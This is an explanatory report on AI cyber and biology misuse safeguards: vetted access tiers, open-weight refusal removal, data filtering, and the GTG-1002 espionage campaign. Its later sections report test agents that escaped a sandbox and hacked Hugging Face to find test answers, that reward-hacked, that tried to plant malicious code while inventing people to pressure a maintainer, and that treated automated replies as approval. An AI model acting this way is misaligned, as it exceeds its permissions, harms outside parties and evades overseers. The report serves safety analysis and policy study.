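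Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government ID. Since 1 October, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in using a secret that can't be copied to another device. An organisation applies through its administrator and describes its security work and capabilities.

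What approval unlocks depends on the model, as the following selection from OpenAI's help pages shows:

| | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
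| **GPT-6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher therefore can't apply for fewer refusals from Astra, the model that crossed OpenAI's highest danger threshold for hacking. OpenAI says it is working to extend this option to Blue and suggests using GPT-6 Sol in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra has a stricter rule than the other Astra model, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have loosened its policy yet.

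After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it must then be switched on for each request. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, an organisation must also connect from an IP address on OpenAI's list.

OpenAI's help pages are less specific than Anthropic's about logs. According to them, approval doesn't change data retention. Under its terms for organisations, OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary, and customers must immediately report any suspected misuse of their accounts. An individual who removes the hardware key can lose approval and has to verify their identity again.

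### What access control adds to refusal training

Computer security has standard terms for most of these measures:

| Term | What it establishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentication** | That users are who they claim to be | ID checks, hardware keys |
| **Authorisation** | What each user may do | Access tiers, consent from the target's owner |
| **Least privilege** | That nobody has more access than the work requires | Limits on approved users, Daybreak's "off" setting |
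| **Audit** | What users did with their access | Stored prompts, human review of flagged conversations |

Refusal training provides none of this, because the model's response depends only on the text it receives. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again within seconds. An outsider who wants access to GPT-6 Cyber needs a false or stolen identity, which usually takes longer to obtain, and the developer can revoke that access.

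The limits on approved users reduce the damage from stolen accounts. If each account had a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 7% (1 − 0.999⁷⁵) in a team of 75 and about 86% in an organisation with 2,000 approved users. These figures are rough because accounts in one company share weaknesses, but they show why Anthropic caps the more dangerous tiers. An organisation that exceeds its cap in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

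The weakest part of verification is confirming that a customer is authorised to attack a particular target. The companies can check a passport, but they mostly take the customer's word that they have permission. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm it, and OpenAI's customers promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Somebody who breaks that promise may be hard to distinguish from an honest tester in the logs until the victim complains.

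### Who gets shut out, and who decides

The public safeguards are strict enough that many defenders need these schemes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had been getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Approval can be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude blocking its author's work in the morning and Anthropic approving him the same afternoon.

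The higher tiers are harder for small defenders to enter. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security and can show recent client work. A person working alone can't qualify, however talented. Both developers can reply that most defensive work doesn't need these tiers. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code and fix known flaws, and the company also offers a scanner, Claude Security, that now runs on Mythos 5.2. Users of Mythos-based scanning receive a description of the flaw or a patch but can't get the model to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This helps a hospital secure its software but is much less useful to a researcher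 who studies how attacks work.

Foreign researchers face obstacles that a better application may not remove. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In October Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capability, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. An honest university in an authoritarian country could still fail on the last point. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. But the US government helps review applications for the top tier, so the operator of a foreign power grid may need US officials to view it favourably before it can get the strongest tools for testing its own systems.

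Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, and that AI companies now help decide who gets it. These companies also sell their own products. A competitor of Claude Security can apply to build a product on Anthropic's programme if the product's customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. This restriction has a good safety reason, because such products would give the model's abilities to people nobody had vetted. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular refusal was about safety or competition.

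Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI discovered a technical error in its verification process, it removed the affected users' access, apologised and asked them to reapply, without promising to restore their access. An independent appeals body would help, but neither company's published rules mention one.

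OpenAI says it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse, and its contract puts much of the remaining cost on customers. If anyone uses an organisation's credentials in violation of the terms, the organisation must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims, without the usual limits on the organisation's liability. Read strictly, this applies even if a thief steals an approved account. Customers therefore have a strong reason to guard their accounts, but a large bank can bear the risk much more easily than a five-person security firm.

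Besides submitting a passport and a selfie, users give up some privacy when their conversations are retained. A defender's conversations with a model may describe unpatched flaws in the defender's own network, so a 30-day record of them would be valuable to a spy. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but the system wasn't generally available by December. Until it is, organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention, while others have to trust Anthropic's security.

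### Whether the same approach suits biology

Anthropic already has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets researchers apply for access to more of Mythos 5.2's biology abilities. This is separate from the cyber programme, whose members still face the ordinary biology safeguards.

In some ways, vetting should work better in biology. Dangerous laboratory work needs premises, equipment and materials, so a developer can vet the institution as well as the person. Anthropic also designed its original weapons safeguards mainly to stop people with basic technical training. Few of them could pass as members of an established virology laboratory, and the experts who could pass would gain less from the model, at least for known pathogens.

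The greater problem is what happens when vetting fails. Suppose access for one more user brings a benefit *b*, the chance of misuse is *q*, the damage from misuse is *L*, and the developer and defenders can avert a share *r* of that damage by reacting quickly. Access is then worthwhile if

*b* > *q* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

In hacking, *r* can be fairly high, because a developer can close the account and the owners of vulnerable software can patch it. A pathogen can't be patched this way, and closing an account doesn't take back the instructions for making one. If *r* were 90% for hacking and zero for biology, and the damage were equal, vetting would have to make biological misuse ten times rarer than hacking misuse for the same benefit to justify the risk. An epidemic could do far more damage than hacking, so misuse might have to be rarer still.

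Auditing use and withdrawing access are therefore less effective in biology, so the initial decision to grant access matters more. A developer could compensate by approving a single project instead of a person's whole field of work, and by requiring a second scientist to approve the riskiest requests. It could also give researchers only finished results, as the Mythos-based scanner does. That might suit a scientist who wants a harmless protein designed, but it wouldn't help when the finished result is itself a dangerous laboratory protocol.

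## Safeguards in models anyone can download

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet users because people reach their models through the companies' servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. Most misuse safeguards stay on the developer's servers, as they do when a model is stolen.

### What survives the download

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
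|---|---|
| **Classifiers, monitoring, account bans** | Work only where whoever runs the model chooses to use them |
| **Patches for jailbreaks** | Reach only the people who install them |
| **Refusal training** | Comes with the weights, but further training can remove it |
| **Gaps in the model's knowledge** | Remain until someone trains the model to fill them or supplies the information |

Removing refusals from a model anyone can download is cheap. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to comply with harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Anthropic later weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing,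 according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered model did about as well as the original on a test of scientific ability.

Most attackers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. One professional team can strip them and republish the model for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI. A company can also weaken refusal training by accident when it retrains a model on its own harmless data. Refusal training still stops some casual misuse by people who run the model as published, but a developer can't rely on it to stop anyone determined.

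In a safety case, an open-weight developer has to argue inability by showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability even after someone has tried to add it through training.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can create this gap in a model's knowledge by deleting dangerous material from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. They trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

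Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list typical of risky biology. The stricter version deleted all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original four-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they used a harder version in which the models couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

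O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of the filtering would last by retraining the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Attackers could usually undo earlier methods, which developers apply after training, within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the rival method they tested.

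The attack's 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise. But only one group has to make such a dataset if it then shares the data or the retrained model.

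The method also has a weakness that can be exploited without retraining. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects helped, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for 50 scattered papers that a capable model could combine. The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because the developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted biology database only for vetted users.

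### What the later studies add

Deleting whole documents wastes good text when only a few lines are dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates normal training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at the unwanted subject. With a model of one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. This is a large gain if the amount of text is what limits attackers. However, the experiment used ordinary medicine as the unwanted subject, and nobody has shown the same result for a model large enough to worry about.

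*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models and found that larger models tended to lose more of the related ability. This is some evidence against the possibility that larger models can work out what the developer removed. It may not apply to chatbots, because the biology models learn from protein sequences and don't reason in words. The study still calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

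How much data a developer removes seems to matter too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved, and found no clear difference in biology.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents, whereas an attacker's skills overlap heavily with a programmer's. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks and defence from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a version without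 these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Even if they are right, the filtered model was better at hacking than its predecessor.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers used to test an open-weight model much as they tested a closed one, by checking how often it refused. Refusal rates are weak evidence of safety when anyone can alter the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI instead tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

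The researchers removed the model's refusals and then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version with a web browser and data that experts had helped to collect, and the hacking version on 264 exercises from security competitions. They compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

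The biology version improved substantially but beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four in-house tests, by one point. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of unaltered gpt-oss. The hacking version barely improved, and without hints it failed every simulated network attack. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, and OpenAI released it.

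The researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also didn't try to put the deleted documents back, so they may have understated the danger. The larger problem is that they ran the test once, with the methods of 2025, while the weights will be available to people with better methods for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little to what is available, could eventually reach a dangerous level. Severity scores have the same problem with moving baselines.

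### What open-weight developers do in 2026

Other developers have taken up the practice. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company Thinking Machines, before releasing its Inkling models, retrained them to comply with harmful requests. The company also had four outside organisations test Inkling, and it found no new uplift over existing open-weight models. As described, the retraining made for a weaker test than OpenAI's, because it removed the models' refusals without also training them to be good at causing harm.

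Tse and colleagues want to require tests under hostile retraining before any open-weight release near the frontier. They also want lower danger thresholds than for closed models, arguing that a developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it. Their framework suspends the release of a model in the "red" zone and allows only restricted or gradual release in the "yellow" one. It doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, so that decision is largely left to the developer.

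Z.ai had already tried a gradual release. In August, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay was a change of practice, but two weeks gives defenders very little time, since many companies take months to install a patch. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control the model after publishing the weights.

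### A lag of four to seven months

Open-weight models limit how long a closed model's safeguards can be useful. Once a downloadable model has the same ability, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak the closed one.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

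The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4-Pro matched one five months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new, so its lag on that test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had fewer of them. It also says its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

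The institute was careful not to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. In September, Anthropic reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to release publicly in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. If the result is right, though, the lag on that benchmark was only about four months. The gap with the newest closed models can still be wide. UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a large margin on exploits, though its safeguards did nothing to stop it from trying (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

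A safeguard on a closed model therefore gives defenders time. Suppose they need eight months to find and fix the flaws that a new closed model can exploit. If attackers can download an equivalent model after ten months, defenders finish two months ahead of them, but if it is available after four, defenders are exposed for four months. The safeguard is equally strong in both cases, but its value depends on how soon other developers publish an equivalent model and how quickly defenders work. This is a good argument for programmes like Glasswing, which immediately use a guarded model for defence.

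These estimates cover only hacking. Because pathogens can't be patched like software, the same delay might be much less useful in biology, unless governments used it for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### No perimeter to defend

Security engineers usually protect a system by controlling who can reach it, but they cannot do this when a model's weights are public. One response is to make whoever runs the model responsible for the controls, as Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They say a company should use cryptographic signatures to check that its copy has not been altered, then add the safeguards that a closed developer would otherwise have provided. This protects a bank from a tampered model, but it does not stop a criminal from running the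 model at home without safeguards, so security engineers have to defend the possible targets of misuse instead.

A safety engineer would ask whether the hazard has to be there. A factory that no longer stores chlorine can't release it, through either a burst valve or sabotage. Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data follows the same idea, and it also works regardless of anyone's intent. But an attacker can try to retrain the model on what was removed, so researchers measure filtering by how much hostile retraining it withstands. Filtering therefore combines a method from safety with a test from security. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats both as parts of one research programme, which runs from the choice of training data to monitoring how people use the models after release.

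### The case for open release

Open-weight models are useful to defenders partly because nobody can refuse them access. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards of closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. A vetting scheme could also have solved this problem, but only if Hugging Face had been approved before it needed help.

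A defender who runs a model privately also doesn't have to send details of unpatched flaws to an AI company, and can't lose access overnight because of a government order, as Fable 5's users did. Open weights help researchers too. Thinking Machines argues that people know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study the weights directly.

In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models. Anthropic didn't sign, and one of its executives has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Both sides have commercial interests. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that when flaws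 in open models are visible to everyone, people can also fix them. That is a good argument about flaws that endanger a model's users, but it works less well for misuse because an attacker can keep the unfixed copy.

Even for hacking, it is still unclear whether defenders gain more than attackers. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, the researcher Nathan Lambert questioned his own view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Such a wave is hard to interpret because it may mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders are finally finding old flaws. The case for releasing everything is weaker in biology, but filtering has also worked best there so far. A developer could therefore leave out the most dangerous biology and still publish a model that is useful for nearly everything else.

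## Break-ins with and without a malicious user

Developers design misuse safeguards to stop people who want to cause harm. But in July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) broke into other organisations' computers when nobody had asked them to. Lin and colleagues separate security from safety by intent, so they would have to call these break-ins a safety problem and an ordinary espionage campaign a security problem, though the victims might find that distinction strange.

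### Spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

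The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each task looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for real security firms that were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators mostly just approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or deciding which data to take.

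Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. This division of work is a reasonable measure of how much labour the spies saved, but it measures responsibility poorly because choosing a victim takes very little time.

Outsiders can't easily check this account. Anthropic named no victims, didn't explain how it identified the group, and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks. According to its report, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. They also relied mainly on freely available hacking tools. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence that a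 model can speed up skilled attackers' work than that it can give them new abilities.

The sustained activity eventually exposed the operators, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims and authorities. It then improved its hacking classifiers and began work on earlier detection. All of these measures are misuse safeguards, and the team that investigated the campaign belongs to Anthropic's Safeguards organisation.

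### Agents that went looking for test answers

The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it didn't intend to release. The prototype was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them.

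The agents got out through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they reached the internet on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at an unnamed storage company, broke into an application run by a customer of the hosting company Modal, and took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

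Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably the intruders. Part of the evidence was that both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

One cause was that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, and they became more likely to try something outside the rules the longer they worked.

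Training had also rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI found many cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received the reward anyway. Cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the prototype.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen them use the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the software service, so they took it offline and repaired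 it. The tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents got out again.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the training and the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which was responsible for both.

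### UK AISI's test in July

UK AISI had a similar problem later that month, although its agents didn't escape from anything. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

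In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The task was hard, as at OpenAI, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told them to use the internet only to download tools, and it isn't sure when they recognised that their targets were real. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that one agent noted it was on "real GitHub", the site that hosts the project, and carried on.

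### The same breach with different remedies

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | UK AISI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the targets** | Human operators | The agents | The agents |
| **Purpose** | Espionage | Finding answers to a test | Solving a test |
| **Misuse safeguards** | In place, but the operators got past them | Cyber classifiers off | Cyber classifiers off |
| **Main remedies** | Account bans, better classifiers and detection | Stronger isolation, monitoring, changes to training | Tighter internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

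Hugging Face had to respond like any victim of a break-in, for example by replacing stolen credentials, whether or not anyone had wanted to harm it. Victims also can't easily tell an intruder's purpose from inside the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions that by December, people were wondering whether AI-assisted attackers or rogue AI had caused a series of hacks and outages at companies and government agencies.

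The intruder's purpose matters to the victim after a break-in. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access on to other teams for continued spying. In the Hugging Face case, Fortune (2026) reported that an employee who worked on the company's analysis concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the company had to assume the worst until it knew that.

Under the older definitions, the incident's label depends on whose system is considered. For OpenAI, the system is the model, which harmed the outside world without any person intending it, so the incident is a safety matter by both cause and direction. For Hugging Face, the system is its servers, and the harm came from outside, so the incident is a security matter by direction. People in the industry also disagreed about the label. OpenAI published its first notice under the heading "Security", while Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's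 frontier red team, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Here it is more useful to ask whether the target's owner had agreed than what anyone intended, because an investigator can establish consent without deciding what a model intended. GTG-1002 lied about having permission. OpenAI's and AISI's agents had permission to attack certain test systems but went beyond it. In all three cases, somebody's computers or project became a target without consent.

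### Which misuse safeguards would have helped

OpenAI found that its classifiers would have flagged the models' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. Because ExploitGym's tasks require working attacks, leaving the classifiers on would probably have blocked the assigned work as well as the break-in, and OpenAI couldn't have measured what it wanted to.

Safeguards that look for a malicious person or request would have helped less. Nobody asked for a break-in at Hugging Face, so there was no such request to refuse. An identity check would have approved both OpenAI and AISI. The cyber access schemes have the same limitation, because a verified company could have a similar accident while testing its own network with a less restricted model.

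Misuse safeguards even hindered the response, when those of closed models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack.

Monitoring helps against both spies and stray agents, provided it covers what the model does as well as what the user asks. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads a model's reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make such models over 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding systems. These tests are encouraging, but OpenAI ran them after it knew what had happened, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

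AISI tried to measure the remaining tendency before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk, and the cyber classifiers were again off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

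Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI clarified that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, also without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the company's most aligned model to date. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying one. Its evidence is that Astra's advantage shrinks to a factor of two or three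 in realistic work environments.

That explanation is plausible, but there are others. AISI's percentages count *completed* attacks, so a more skilled model would score higher even if it attempted attacks no more often. Astra may also have detected the simulation and behaved differently. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results. Neither test measures the attack rate for Astra as customers use it. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but thinks sandboxing and monitoring may be needed too.

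### Treating the model as the adversary

Security teams could bring these incidents into their field by treating the model itself as the adversary. Their threat model could be "an agent with strong hacking skills that wants a high test score". AISI now applies much the same principle to its own tests, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

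Treating the agents as attackers would probably have changed some of OpenAI's decisions. The staff on call in June would hardly have let a human intruder keep probing the research network just because he was taking a test. This approach would also have justified several independent barriers, so that one flaw in a software service couldn't open a route to the internet. OpenAI has since adopted it for its high-risk research.

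The main objection is that it hides what went wrong in training. A bank can't change what burglars want, so it builds a better vault. But OpenAI made its agents and had rewarded some of them for cheating. If it had strengthened the sandbox and changed nothing else, the next model might have been just as inclined to break out and better at doing so.

Barriers also become less effective as models improve. AISI spent five months building a hardened simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to beat. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the test had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and an error in the network gave them a better starting position than AISI had planned. Even so, a developer shouldn't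 count on a sandbox that contained one model to contain its successor. OpenAI says that monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities increase.

Calling the model an adversary may also make the developer look like a victim. OpenAI chose the test, disabled the classifiers and continued after the warnings. With GTG-1002, a company could argue that criminals had abused its product, but the harm to Hugging Face involved no malicious user whom OpenAI could blame.

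The objection applies to using "adversary" to explain what went wrong. It applies much less when the people who build sandboxes take an adversary as their working assumption, as long as others are responsible for fixing the training. OpenAI's plan adds network barriers and monitoring, and it also addresses training by penalising unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a run.

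It also changes who responds. OpenAI found that such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that in early July the leaders of incident response hadn't understood what the agents' messages meant. The new monitors alert security and research staff together. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

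## Which government bodies test safeguards in Britain and the United States

The British government body that tests AI models, the AI Safety Institute, became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The British team that tests misuse safeguards carried on much as before. The larger change came in the United States a year later, when an executive order let the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special attention.

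### Britain's new name

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes a broad mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Before the name change, the institute drew up a list of test priorities that begins with misuse, meaning the help that models could give to people who want to carry out chemical, biological or computer attacks. The effects of AI on individuals and society, such as the manipulation of people's beliefs, come after that.

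Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He wanted it to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Weapons and cyberattacks were already priorities, so the main addition was other crime. A new criminal misuse team would study it with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

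Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But both statements are hard to reconcile with a new team, or with the promise in the same release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek described the government as putting national security ahead of wider social harms, while MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role. Both descriptions fit, because the government ruled out work on bias, which is usually unintentional, but expanded the institute's remit on misuse safeguards by adding several deliberate crimes.

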